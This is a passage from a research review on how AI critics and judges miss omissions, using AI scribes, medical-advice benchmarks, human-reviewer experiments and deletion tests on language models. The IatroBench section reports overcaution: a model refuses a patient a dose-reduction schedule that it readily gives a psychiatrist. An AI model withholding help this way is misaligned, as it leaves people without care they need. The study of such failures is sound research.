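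The way the errors were searched for partly explains the difference. A model checked every note in 12 passes. Eleven each looked for a particular kind of error, such as a wrong dose or an invented fact, and only one of those looked for omissions. The twelfth looked for anything else. The census also counts an error again if a second pass finds it, so the 618 findings correspond to roughly 265 distinct errors. A wrong statement that fits several categories has more chances to be counted repeatedly than a missing fact does.

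Two models then reviewed the candidates, with instructions to refute any they defensibly could, and a third model settled disagreements. The reviewers upheld 24.6% of the candidates from the search for invented facts, but only 6.1% of those from the search for omissions. A reviewer can defend an omission by arguing that the fact wasn't important enough to include, while an invented fact is hard to defend once the transcript shows that nobody said it.

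One of the two reviewing models later reread 40 of the rejected omissions and classified the reasons for rejection, so it was partly checking its own verdicts. It classed about two thirds as immaterial or not required in that kind of note. In another quarter, the reviewers had found the missing fact elsewhere in the note. Rejecting those is reasonable if a fact only has to appear somewhere in the note, but a doctor who doesn't find an allergy in the allergy section may not search the rest.

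The set-up also produced extra errors of commission. The scribes had no patient records and often filled gaps with invented names, sexes and dates. These inventions account for 137 of the 618 findings, and a scribe connected to a hospital's records might avoid many of them.

Differences between products also widen the range, as Biro and colleagues' two scribes show, and so does the choice of reviewer. When the two models in the census separately judged the same sample of candidates under the same instruction, omissions made up 22.3% of the errors one upheld and 33.9% of those the other upheld. This difference is sizeable but much smaller than the gap between the census and the checklist audits. The rest of that gap probably comes from how the researchers searched for errors and what they expected a note to contain, though no study has varied these while keeping the notes the same.

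The share of an AI scribe's errors that are omissions can also depend on its inputs. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a scribe that used both video and audio documented simulated medication histories. It got 46 of 2,160 data points wrong, and only 10 of those errors were omissions. *One note in three* reports that adding video removed almost all the omissions that occurred with audio alone. An omission share measured with one product set-up may therefore not hold for another.

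### Medical advice

A chatbot that gives medical advice can also do harm by leaving something out. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on 60 medical scenarios, most written so that the clinically right answer conflicts with a safety-trained model's caution. Gringras, a physician, wrote a reference list of six to eight critical actions for each scenario.

Claude Opus 4.6 graded 785 responses against these lists. It scored omission harm from 0 to 4 and commission harm from 0 to 3. The averages were:

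| Model | Omission harm (0–4) | Commission harm (0–3) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.28 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.13 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.87 | 0.27 |
| Mistral Large | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.16 |

These are severity scores on different scales, so they can't show what share of the models' errors were omissions. The scenarios also aren't typical because, apart from six controls, Gringras kept only those likely to make several models overcautious. The benchmark therefore contains many omissions by design.

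Still, a test of harmful statements alone would miss a large difference between Llama 4 and Mistral Large. Their commission harm is almost the same, but Llama 4's omission harm is more than two and a half times as high. GPT-5.2 has the second-worst omission score, but that score is less informative because 18 of its 125 responses were empty and received the maximum of 4. Without them, its average is 0.64, the lowest of the six models. Most of its empty responses in the main run had used up the output limit without producing any visible text, so they may reflect the test settings.

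Some responses omitted information that the model could provide. Twenty-two pairs of scenarios present a similar case once as a patient's question and once as a doctor's. In one pair, a patient taking alprazolam, a sedative that is dangerous to stop suddenly, has ten days of pills left and no doctor willing to prescribe more. The patient asks for a schedule to reduce the dose. Claude Opus 4.6 refused in all five graded responses and suggested places to seek a prescription. When a psychiatrist asked, it gave a schedule all five times.

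Opus, grading its own answers, gave the patient versions an average omission harm of 2.0 and the psychiatrist versions 0.2. A second judge, Gemini 3 Flash, gave all ten responses 0. Across the benchmark, Gemini found no omission harm in 477 (87%) of the 551 responses in which Opus found some.

The two judges used different rubrics, so their scores don't show that Gemini can't detect omissions. Opus first checked each critical action in turn, much like a series of closed checks. Gemini's rubric capped omission harm at 1 for any response that offered "at least one concrete, actionable path forward", and sending the patient to an emergency department met that condition. Two physicians who used Gemini's rubric on 100 responses agreed with Gemini about as well as they agreed with each other, or better. A more capable judge might therefore have given similar scores with the same rubric.

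Reviewers could also disagree about whether the missing schedule is a flaw. Gringras acknowledges that ten days is too short to stop the drug safely, and that no guideline endorses the particular schedule in the reference answer. A physician who thinks such patients should reduce the dose only under supervision could reasonably score the refusal as harmless.

### What the mix does to a headline score

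We can put these shares into the formula from the first section, which weights a critic's recall on each type of flaw by that type's share. Suppose, for illustration, that a critic has a recall of 0.9 on commissions and 0.3 on omissions. In a test where 5% of the flaws are omissions, its overall recall is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.87. In work where 75% are omissions, it is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.45.

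The next table applies these two invented recalls to several of the shares in this section. The first column lists only the source of each mix, because none of these studies measured such a critic.

| Source of the mix | Omissions as a share of flaws | Overall recall (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical test | 5% | 0.87 |
| *One note in three* | 23% | 0.76 |
| Biro and colleagues, second product | 54% | 0.58 |
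| Guo and colleagues, GPT-5.4 | 75% | 0.45 |
| Anderson and colleagues | 76% | 0.44 |
| Kernberg and colleagues | 86% | 0.38 |

With these recalls, each additional 10 percentage points of omissions lowers the overall score by 6 points, because the two recalls differ by 0.6. If the critic were equally good at finding both types, the share of omissions wouldn't affect the score. Even at the lowest observed share, the score is 11 points lower than on the hypothetical test, so the argument doesn't depend on the checklist audits being right.

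The calculation assumes that the critic finds natural flaws of each type as often as planted ones, which may not be true. It also counts every flaw equally. Someone who cares mainly about dangerous flaws would need the share of omissions among dangerous flaws instead.

### A longer list finds more omissions

One objection to all these counts is that whoever writes the reference list decides how many omissions there are. A note with three wrong statements might lack two items from a short list of essentials, so omissions would be 40% of its five flaws. The same note might lack twelve items from a longer list, which would raise the share to 80%.

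This objection most weakens the two checklist audits, in which experts decided in advance what a note should contain. Anderson and colleagues found 16.4 errors per case, but judged that only 3.0 could cause moderate or severe harm. A shorter checklist would have removed many of the others, but it might not have much changed the share that were omissions. Of the 13 errors that could cause severe harm or death, nine involved omissions, including two in which the note left out a pregnant patient's aspirin allergy. Thirteen errors are too few for a precise estimate, but they are evidence against the idea that omissions are mostly trivial.

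Biro and colleagues had no fixed list, so their count depends on what the residents considered key information. Their standard is probably closer to what a working doctor would notice, but harder for others to reproduce.

*One note in three* tested the effect of the review standard. One of the reviewing models judged 1,295 candidates again, this time keeping anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. Under this more lenient standard it upheld 1,023, compared with 134 under the original procedure, but the share of omissions rose only from 23.9% to 28.2%. Both reviews started from the same candidates, so the experiment can't show what would have happened if the first search had used a longer list.

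The objection is weaker against Guo and colleagues' count, because the official tests define what each patch must do. An acceptable patch could still be counted as an omission if a test checks for more than the issue required. But a more serious weakness of the count is that missing code can be hard to distinguish from wrong code.

IatroBench is more exposed, since one physician wrote all the reference answers and lists of critical actions. Opus, using the checklist, and the two physicians, using the other rubric, all scored the same seven responses. Opus's omission harm scores averaged 1.43, while the physicians' averaged 0.14 and 0.00. Seven responses are too few to show which rubric is better, but the choice of rubric can clearly determine whether there is much omission harm to report.

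A longer list can change a critic's recall as well as the share of omissions, because the added items are likely to be less important and a critic may reasonably leave them out of its report. Combining a share from a long list with a recall from a short one could therefore be misleading. Anyone who reweights a critic's score should take both numbers from lists of similar strictness.

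## What experiments on human reviewers show

Much of the evidence about how well AI critics work comes from people, who write the planted flaws, notice the natural ones and judge whether a critic's comments are right. If people overlook missing material more often than wrong material, tests that rely on them will have the same weakness. Experiments on this question, the earliest of which used pigeons, have had mixed results.

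### Learning from a dot that isn't there

In the late 1960s, the psychologist H. M. Jenkins and his student Robert Sainsbury trained pigeons to peck at a lit key for a reward. The key was plain on some trials and had a small black dot on others. One group earned the reward only when the dot was present (the feature-positive rule), and the other only when it was absent (the feature-negative rule). Both groups saw the same two displays, but the feature-positive birds learned far better. In *The Role of Distinguishing Features in Discrimination Learning* (1969), Sainsbury reported that birds with the feature-negative rule did not learn to tell the displays apart when they saw one at a time.

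Sainsbury's thesis tests an explanation that depends on where the birds peck. Suppose the dot appears on half the trials. Under the feature-positive rule, a peck at the dot is always rewarded, while a peck at the plain part of the key is rewarded half the time, so the bird shifts its pecking to the dot. When a display has no dot, the bird has no target and stops pecking. Under the feature-negative rule, a peck at the dot is never rewarded, so the bird shifts to the plain part of the key. The plain part is present on every trial, and pecks at it are still rewarded half the time, which is enough to keep the bird pecking at both displays.

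If this is right, feature-positive birds should aim at the dot and feature-negative birds should avoid it. The effect should also shrink when the parts of the display are too close together for the bird to easily peck at one without the other. Sainsbury ran an experiment on each prediction, and the results supported the theory.

However, an absence isn't always harder to learn from than a presence, and the size of what is missing seems to matter. When other researchers varied the size of the feature, pigeons learned the feature-positive rule faster if the feature filled 0.5% of the display, but the feature-negative rule faster if it filled 7%.

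Newman, Wolff and Hearst reported the feature-positive effect in adult humans in 1980. In later experiments, McCann, Dykeman and colleagues (1986), in *Identity Relation Can Serve as the Distinguishing Feature*, showed adults cards with letters on them, where the feature was a pair of matching letters on one side. People who had to learn that the match marked the correct choice needed significantly fewer trials than people who had to learn that its absence did. Tufts University's teaching page *CONCEPTS* describes a classroom version in which students choose between pairs of numbers and immediately find out whether they were right. The vast majority learn the feature-positive rule within ten trials, but almost nobody learns the feature-negative rule within twenty.

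All these participants had to discover a rule from feedback, whereas a reviewer usually knows the rule already. For example, someone reviewing the unchecked account function has the specification and only has to notice that the code never checks who is asking.

Visual search is a closer match because the searchers know what they are looking for. People find a circle with a line through it equally fast however many plain circles surround it. When they look for a plain circle among circles with lines, the search time rises steadily with the number of circles, which suggests that they inspect them one by one. Finding an absence in a long document may be slow for the same reason. It may be even harder, because a missing check, unlike a plain circle, can leave nothing to look at.

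### Fault trees with branches removed

A fault tree sorts the ways something can go wrong into branches. In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein used one for a car that won't start, with seven main branches: battery charge, starting system, ignition system, fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". Participants imagined 100 cases of a car failing to start and estimated how many belonged to each branch.

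Other participants saw a pruned tree, with three of the main branches removed. The causes on those branches were still just as common, so their cases should have moved to "all other problems". For instance, if people with the full tree assign 38 cases to the three branches and 6 to "all other problems", people with the pruned tree should assign 44 to "all other problems". Their estimates for that branch rose, but not nearly enough. Experienced mechanics made the same mistake as students, and their estimate rose only about half as much as it should have.

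The "all other problems" branch works much like an open question, since it prompts people to think of causes that nobody has named, while a named branch is more like a closed check. The experiment therefore suggests that an open question is a poor substitute for a list, even among people who could have written the list themselves.

Psychologists have disagreed about why this happens. One explanation, availability, is that people don't think of causes they can't see. Hirt and Castellan argued in 1988 that people instead redefine the branches that remain. Someone who sees no battery branch may remember batteries but count a flat battery as a fault of the starting system. A third possibility, credibility, is that participants assume a researcher's tree leaves out nothing important.

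Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested all three explanations. They varied how credible the cover story was, and separately measured which causes people came up with and how they sorted causes into branches. Availability was a broad problem, and ambiguity about where causes belonged made the problem worse whenever the tree's designers couldn't eliminate that ambiguity. Credibility explained none of the shortfall.

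*Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005) proposes another explanation, that people start by giving every branch an equal share of the probability and then adjust too little. With seven branches, each starts at 1/7, or about 14%. Removing three named branches leaves four, so the starting share for "all other problems" rises to 25%. But that category now also covers the three removed branches, so by the original equal shares it should have risen to 4/7, or about 57%. A large shortfall can therefore arise even if nobody has forgotten a cause. The paper's five studies found this bias with continuous quantities as well as separate events, and the paper argues that earlier explanations can't fully account for the bias.

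The dispute matters for reviewing because the explanations imply different remedies. If causes don't come to mind, a reviewer needs prompts that name them. If people just sort causes differently or spread their estimates too evenly, they may still notice a missing safeguard when they read a piece of work. Russo and Kolzow's study is the better guide here because they looked directly at which causes people generated. None of these experiments asked anyone to review finished work, so they are better evidence of how people judge the completeness of a list than of how many omissions a reviewer would report.

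Knowledge of the subject helps only partly. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the domain were more accurate with pruned trees than people who knew less, but they still didn't adjust fully. In the 2005 paper, the bias also shrank with domain knowledge, but leading experts in decision analysis were still susceptible to it.

### Inspecting software

Basili and Selby (1987), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, had 32 professional programmers and 42 advanced students look for faults in small programs using three methods. In code reading, they worked out what each part of the program did and compared the result with the specification. In functional testing, they derived test cases from the specification without looking at the code. In structural testing, they read the code and wrote tests until every statement had run.

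Basili and Selby classified the faults as omissions or commissions. Code readers and functional testers found more of the omissions than structural testers did. This makes sense because a structural tester tries to run every line of code, and a missing check adds no line to run. Code readers and functional testers compare the program with its specification, which can reveal that something is absent. The result shows that a reviewer's method can affect how many omissions they find. It doesn't establish that omissions are harder to find than commissions, because it compares methods with each other.

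*Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections* (Porter, Votta and Basili, 1995) describes an experiment in which 48 graduate students in computer science, working in teams of three, looked for faults in requirements documents for software systems. Some reviewers had no particular method, some had a checklist, and some had a "scenario", a procedure for finding one class of fault. One scenario dealt with ambiguous or missing functionality.

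Reviewers with scenarios found more faults than the others. They did better on the faults their scenarios targeted and no worse on the rest, so looking for missing functionality didn't seem to distract them from other problems. Reviewers with checklists did no better than those with no method. A team that wants to catch omissions may therefore need to tell reviewers how to look for them, since adding completeness to a checklist may not be enough. The size of the benefit is uncertain, because later replications didn't all find an advantage for scenarios.

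### Physicians who caught both kinds equally often

The most direct evidence against a human bias comes from medicine. In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients, some of which contained planted errors. Fox and colleagues report that the physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each.

This result deserves more weight than those of the pigeon or fault-tree experiments because the participants were professionals doing a task they might do at work, on the kind of text AI critics review. If physicians generally found it much harder to notice a missing warning than a wrong fact, the difference should have shown up here. Fox and colleagues conclude that people miss omissions, but not disproportionately, and that the large gap they measured in model judges seems to be characteristic of machines.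 They treat the comparison as only indicative, because the physicians had a different task and different texts from the models.

Expertise is one of several possible reasons these physicians showed no gap. A doctor who reads a reply to a patient with a worrying symptom has a good idea of what it should contain and can check the draft against that. The fault-tree studies give this explanation some support, since people with more knowledge were less affected by missing branches. But expertise also helps a doctor notice wrong facts, so it would close the gap only if it helped more with omissions than with wrong facts.

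Length may matter too. A message to a patient is usually short enough to read in full, while a check that is missing from one file of a program may be in another. A reviewer can often recognise a wrong dose from an excerpt of a clinical note, but needs the whole note to establish that it mentions no allergy. In their study, Fox and colleagues asked a physician, who was also a co-author, whether ten reported omissions that a panel of models had rejected were real. Eight of the ten came with only part of the clinical note. The physician declined to answer two of those eight, and commented on one that judging it would require seeing more of the note.

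The physicians may also have had a clearer standard than most reviewers, because they could check whether the reply provided what the patient had asked for in the message. Basili and Selby's code readers had a similar advantage because they could compare the code with its specification. A doctor who checks an AI scribe's note from memory has no written standard to compare it with.

The physicians may have caught both types of error at similar rates because they were skimming. They missed at least two thirds of each type, and people who skim a draft will overlook a wrong fact about as easily as a missing one. A gap might appear only among reviewers who read closely enough to catch most of the wrong facts. The result also depends on which errors the researchers planted. If the missing items were glaring and the wrong facts subtle, omissions could still be harder to notice in general, despite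 the similar catch rates.

Researchers can't separate these explanations with two catch rates alone. They would have to vary the length of the text, the reviewers' expertise and the availability of a written standard, while keeping the planted flaws equally serious. For now, it would be wrong to assume either that expert reviewers always catch fewer omissions than commissions or that equal rates on short messages carry over to a large program or a research paper.

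### Collections of caught bugs

Real flaws that reviewers have caught, such as McAleese and colleagues' human-detected bugs, could replace planted flaws in these tests. They are more realistic, but a collection of them includes only flaws that somebody noticed.

Suppose that ordinary work contains 60 omissions and 40 commissions, and that reviewers catch 20% of the omissions and 50% of the commissions. They will collect 12 omissions and 20 commissions. Omissions make up 60% of the flaws in the work but only 37.5% of the collection. In general, if *w* is the true share of omissions, and reviewers catch omissions at rate *o* and commissions at rate *c*, then

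share of omissions in the collection = *w* × *o* ÷ (*w* × *o* + (1 − *w*) × *c*).

When *o* equals *c*, as it roughly did for the physicians Biro and colleagues studied, this reduces to *w*, so the collection has the right share of omissions. A developer who collects flaws from reviewers like these has less reason to worry about that share.

Even so, the collection would be unrepresentative, because reviewers mostly catch the omissions that are easy to notice. In an invented example, half of the omissions are conspicuous, half are obscure, and reviewers catch 30% overall, which is within the range for the physicians.

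| Omissions | In the work | Caught by reviewers | In the collection | Recall of a hypothetical critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 50 | 50% | 25 | 80% |
| Obscure | 50 | 10% | 5 | 10% |
| All | 100 | 30% | 30 | 45% in the work, 68% on the collection |

The critic finds 45 of the 100 omissions in the work, but its recall on the collection's omissions is 68%, because 25 of those 30 are conspicuous. The same thing happens with commissions, so recall measured on a collection of caught bugs can be too high for every type of flaw. For omissions, the overestimate is likely to be larger when the gap leaves no trace in the text, since reviewers then have little chance of noticing it.

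This problem remains when reviewers rate how comprehensive a critique is. McAleese and colleagues, for example, had contractors judge whether a critique had missed any severe problems. A contractor can mark a critique down for missing a problem only if they know about it. When the critic and the contractor both overlook a missing permission check, the critique looks complete. A critic that reports the missing check might even score worse if the contractor can't confirm the report and takes it for a false alarm.

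Adding more reviewers helps only if they notice different things. A standard way to estimate how many flaws a piece of work contains, including those nobody has found, is to have two people review it independently, multiply the numbers of flaws they find, and divide by the number they both find. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, of which 60 are visible to an ordinary reader and 40 are omissions that neither reviewer would notice. If each reviewer finds 30 of the visible flaws and 15 of these overlap, the estimate is 30 × 30 ÷ 15 = 60. This correctly counts the visible flaws that both reviewers missed but leaves out all 40 omissions, and the error can't be detected from how much the reviewers agree.

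To find flaws that reviewers miss, a tester needs evidence that doesn't depend on a reader noticing them. The official tests in Guo and colleagues' study are one example, because a test for a missing behaviour fails whether or not a reader would have spotted the gap. Planted deletions have the same advantage. A tester who removes a permission check and confirms that no other code performs the same check knows it is missing, even if every reviewer approves the code.

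## Deletion experiments with language models

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on about the easiest version of the problem. The researchers removed roughly a tenth of a document's lines, showed the model both the original and the shortened copy, and asked which lines were missing. Later experiments withheld the original, making the task much closer to what a critic does.

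### Missing lines with the original alongside

AbsenceBench has 4,302 cases drawn from poems, number sequences, and GitHub pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. The poetry prompt describes a student who is reciting a poem from memory and may have skipped some lines. The pull request cases omit only lines that the change adds or deletes. The original and the copy together average 5,000 tokens, or several pages of text.

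A model could get perfect recall by copying out the whole original, so Fu and colleagues scored the answers with

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall),

where precision is the share of the listed lines that really are missing. They tested 14 models, including these:

| Model | Poems | Number sequences | Pull requests | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
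| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 | 42.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.3 | 37.7 | 28.7 | 30.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.9 | 21.9 | 17.3 | 14.7 |

These are poor results for a task that a short program can do perfectly. To check whether the models were just bad at comparing documents, Fu and colleagues ran a control with lines inserted instead of deleted. Three models found the extra lines with an F1 of about 99.5 in poems and between 86.2 and 97.1 in pull requests. Their scores on deletions in the same two domains were 56.9 points lower on average.

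That figure probably overstates the difference between insertions and deletions. The inserted lines came from a Harry Potter dataset, and the prompt mentioned that they had to do with Harry Potter. A model could pick out a line about Hogwarts in a Victorian poem without looking at the original. A fairer control would insert lines from another poem of the same kind, so that the model would have to compare the two versions in both conditions.

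When Fu and colleagues varied the share of missing lines from zero to a half, models also generally scored lower when fewer lines were missing, at least in the poems and number sequences. They suspect that scattered gaps interrupt a model more often than long ones as it reproduces the text. But some of the effect may come from how F1 is calculated. Suppose a model finds 80% of the missing lines and always lists five lines that aren't missing. If 50 lines are missing, its F1 is 84, but if only 5 are missing, its F1 is 57. Reviewers are usually in the second situation, with one or two checks missing from a long piece of work.

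### Newer scores

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. In June 2026, AbsenceBench's website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still gave results for only the original 14 models. A newer result comes from *Croissant Tasks* (2026), which proposes a standard format for describing machine-learning evaluations. To test the format, its developers had an AI agent rebuild AbsenceBench twice, once from the original paper and once from a description in the new format, and ran Claude 4 Sonnet on both versions.

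Claude 4 Sonnet scored 98.6 on poems and 100 on number sequences in both versions. On pull requests it scored 44.7 in the version with the original prompt, which tells the model to look only at changed lines, and 23.4 in the version with a more generic prompt. These scores were low because it listed many lines that weren't missing, an average of 13 per case in the first version and 26 in the second, when the true number was under 4. It overlooked few deletions, with recall of 99.9% and 92.6% respectively.

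The rerun's first attempt scored much lower overall. The developers got the final figures by splitting the run into batches and repeating those that failed their checks. Even so, the result changes how the 2025 scores look. A model can find nearly all the deletions in pull requests and still have an F1 of 40, so a score that low doesn't mean it missed most of them. Claude 4 Sonnet also dates from 2025, and an agent that can run code could use an ordinary file-comparison tool.

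### Placeholders and the attention hypothesis

Fu and colleagues suggest that the trouble lies in attention, the mechanism by which a transformer (the kind of network behind these models) relates each piece of text to the others. Attention matches each position in the text to other positions by their "keys". Deleted text has no position in the copy and therefore no key, so the model cannot attend to it.

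To test this, Fu and colleagues put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. Average scores rose from 66.9 to 83.3 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 35.5 to 52.1 for GPT-4.1-mini, and from 40.2 to 62.1 for Llama 4 Maverick. A row of underlines also raised scores, but by less. They report an average gain of 35.7%, but this is a relative increase, so it can't be compared directly with the 56.9-point drop. Counting only poems and pull requests, the "missing line" marker recovers about 21 of the 57 points.

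This fits the hypothesis but doesn't establish it. A marker also shows how many lines are missing and where, which would help almost any reader, whatever its architecture. The deleted line also still has keys in the original, so the model's difficulty would have to be in recognising that nothing in the copy matches it, which is a subtler problem than having nowhere to look. Claude 4 Sonnet's near-perfect scores on poems are evidence against a hard limit, assuming it too is a transformer. Fu and colleagues call the idea an initial hypothesis and ask for work on what happens inside the models.

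A model that solves AbsenceBench may still be unable to tell that an unfamiliar program lacks a safeguard. A critic reading the unchecked account function has a specification but no correct copy that includes the permission check, and Fu and colleagues expect models to do worse without the side-by-side comparison. They also tested only the removal of literal text, not of a reasoning step or a piece of evidence.

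### Clinical notes with one fact removed

Fox and colleagues had models, which they call judges, read the transcript of a medical consultation and a note about it, then decide whether the note was good. The judges could check the note against what was said, but had no complete note to compare it with.

The main test set has 495 pairs from 112 consultations. Each pair has a clean note and a copy with one planted flaw. In 293 pairs, the flaw is an omission, made by removing the main statement of a fact. A panel of models then verified the removal. The other 202 pairs have flaws of commission, 95 with an added statement and 107 with an altered one.

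The omissions differ in how much of the fact survives. Suppose a note records a penicillin allergy under "Allergies" and mentions it again later to explain the choice of antibiotic. Removing both mentions is a complete removal (150 pairs). Removing only the first leaves a restatement trace (57 pairs). Fragment traces (86 pairs) fall in between, with part of the removed statement or its immediate neighbour remaining.

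Fox and colleagues built eight judges by combining three two-way choices. They told half the judges to check only whether the transcript supports everything in the note, and the other half to also check whether anything important is missing. Each judge gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10. They asked each judge either once or eight times, combining the eight answers. All eight judges used the same GPT-family model with its reasoning switched off.

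They scored the judges in two ways. Paired discrimination measures whether a judge rates the flawed note below its clean twin:

paired discrimination = share of pairs where the flawed note scores lower + ½ × share of ties.

The best judge on omissions scored the flawed note lower than the other note in 43% of pairs, the same in 41%, and higher in 16%. Counting each tie as half, its result is 0.43 + 0.205, or about 0.63, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

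Paired discrimination shows only what a judge might be capable of, because in practice nobody has the intact version of the note for comparison. Single-note detection, in which the judge gets one note and either flags it or doesn't, is closer to real use. Fox and colleagues call detection usable if it clearly exceeds the false-alarm rate and that rate is 10% or less.

| Told to check | Answer | Times asked | Paired, commissions | Paired, omissions | Omissions flagged | False alarms |
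|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support only | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Support only | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support only | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
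| Support and completeness | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Support and completeness | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Across the eight judges, paired discrimination ranges from 0.79 to 0.94 on commissions and from 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. The test is slightly unfair to the four judges in the top half of the table, because they were not told to look for omissions. A note that has lost a fact is still fully supported by the transcript, so a judge that follows its instructions exactly should score 0.5. The four judges in the bottom half were told to look for omissions, and the best of them reached only 0.634.

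None of the eight judges detected omissions in single notes well enough to be useful. The two yes/no judges that checked completeness flagged about 40% of the notes with omissions, but they also flagged about a third of the clean ones.

### Traces that hide the gap

The best judge did better when more of the fact was gone. Its paired discrimination was 0.690 when the fact was completely removed, 0.607 when a fragment remained and 0.526 when a restatement remained. It also did better on facts graded critical (0.683) than on supporting (0.586) or peripheral ones (0.568). These two patterns overlap somewhat, because 57% of the completely removed facts were critical, compared with 39% of those that left a restatement. When flag rates were compared on the same facts at different levels of removal, the difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

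A second mention of a penicillin allergy probably hides the gap because it suggests that the note has already covered the allergy.

A clinician might object that a note that mentions the allergy anywhere isn't deficient, so the judge is right to pass it. Fox and colleagues reply that in 55 of the 61 pairs where the deleted detail survived elsewhere, it was under a different heading, where a reader who checks only the relevant section would miss it. Their reply is fair for an allergy but weaker for a detail that a doctor would expect to find in the assessment anyway, and in 37 of the 61 pairs the surviving mention was in the assessment and plan. The main results don't depend on this question, since the best judge scored only 0.690 even on complete removals.

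### Rewording, voting and scoring

People who run such judges usually try to improve them by adjusting the prompt. The eight judges differed in three such adjustments, each of which had a small effect on detecting omissions. Asking about completeness raised paired discrimination by 0.052 on average, asking for a score instead of a yes or no raised it by 0.053, and asking eight times raised it by 0.036. On single notes, these adjustments mostly made the judge flag more of everything or less of everything.

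Fox and colleagues also tried three wordings of the prompt for a judge that their company uses in its product. The original prompt states that omissions are not errors. Deleting that line did not help, as the judge flagged 13.1% of the notes with omissions, compared with 16.4% before. Replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised this to 25.6%. The false alarm rate was 12.1% with all three wordings. Wording can therefore help, but the reworded judge's paired discrimination on omissions was still only 0.556.

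Finally, they used an optimiser called GEPA, which runs a prompt on examples, has a model study the mistakes and rewrite the prompt, and keeps the new version if it scores better. In the main search, two optimised prompts looked better on the 20 consultations used to select them. On 47 new consultations, one changed paired discrimination by −0.023 and the other by +0.004, both well within the noise.

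### An open question gives the model nothing to check

These failures fit Fox and colleagues' hypothesis from the first section. A judge looking for a false statement can compare each sentence in the note with the transcript, but a missing fact has no sentence to compare, and rewording or repeating the question doesn't supply one. If this is right, a judge should do better when asked closed questions about specific facts instead of the open question.

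They tested this with a pipeline of several model calls:

1. One call lists the clinically important facts in the transcript, about 39 per consultation, without access to the note.
2. A second stage removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades the rest by severity.
3. The checking stage decides, for each fact, whether the note contains it.
4. The pipeline flags the note if any fact graded critical is absent.

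A simpler version without the grading reached a paired discrimination of 0.786 on omissions in the 47 held-out consultations, compared with 0.570 for a plain judge that gave one score for both support and completeness. On the full test set, the pipeline with the rule in step 4 flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the clean ones.

The rule catches more omissions than averaging does because one missing fact out of 38 hardly changes the share of facts that a note covers. That share averaged 95.3% for clean notes and 92.9% for notes with an omission. On the held-out notes, with false alarms held at 2.1%, a cut-off on that share caught 7.6% of the omissions, while the rule caught 20.6% using the same verdicts.

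The second method came from an early GEPA search. In one call, the judge lists the transcript's facts and then checks the note for each. With reasoning off, it flagged 23.0% of notes with omissions and 21.9% of clean ones. When Fox and colleagues reran it with reasoning on, it gave almost every clean note a perfect 10, so they could flag any note that scored lower. The majority verdict from three runs caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 58.9% of the critical omissions, with a false-alarm rate of 6.2%.

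Both methods fail on notes where a full restatement survives. The pipeline flagged none of these 57 notes, and the single call flagged four, which is about the rate at which it flagged clean notes.

### How much of the gain comes from the list

Further runs on the held-out consultations help separate the effect of the list from the effects of everything else that changed. All figures measure paired discrimination on omissions.

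| Judge | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| One score for support and completeness | 0.570 | 0.670 |
| The same, with the pipeline's list of facts in the prompt | 0.634 | 0.699 |
| The GEPA prompt (list, then check, in one call) | 0.546 | 0.669 |
| Separate verdict on each fact | 0.786 | not run |

Giving the judge the list but still asking for one overall score raises the result from 0.570 to 0.634, which closes about a third of the gap to 0.786. Asking for a verdict on each fact closes the rest. This supports the explanation, though the list helps much less without those verdicts. The 0.634 comes from a single run, and results for such judges varied by about 0.1 between runs.

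Reasoning alone helped more than the list alone. The model may use the extra room to list facts for itself, or it may simply read more carefully, and the scores don't show which. With reasoning on, the plain judge did just as well as the GEPA prompt, which suggests that telling the judge to list facts in a single call added little to its ability to tell the two notes apart. The GEPA prompt did have a usable cut-off, but Fox and colleagues didn't test whether the plain judge with reasoning would have one too. The evidence for listing therefore comes mainly from the pipeline.

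The pipeline might do well only because it repeats the steps used to build the test. Fox and colleagues made the omissions by listing facts from the transcript and removing one, and the pipeline works by listing facts from the transcript and looking for the missing one. In reply, they point to a cruder judge with its own prompts, which listed facts using a different model from the one that built the test and still reached 0.801 on the same held-out pairs, so the gain probably doesn't depend on a particular prompt or model. But any method that lists facts, including the cruder judge, has an advantage on omissions that were chosen from a list.

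### The cost on commissions

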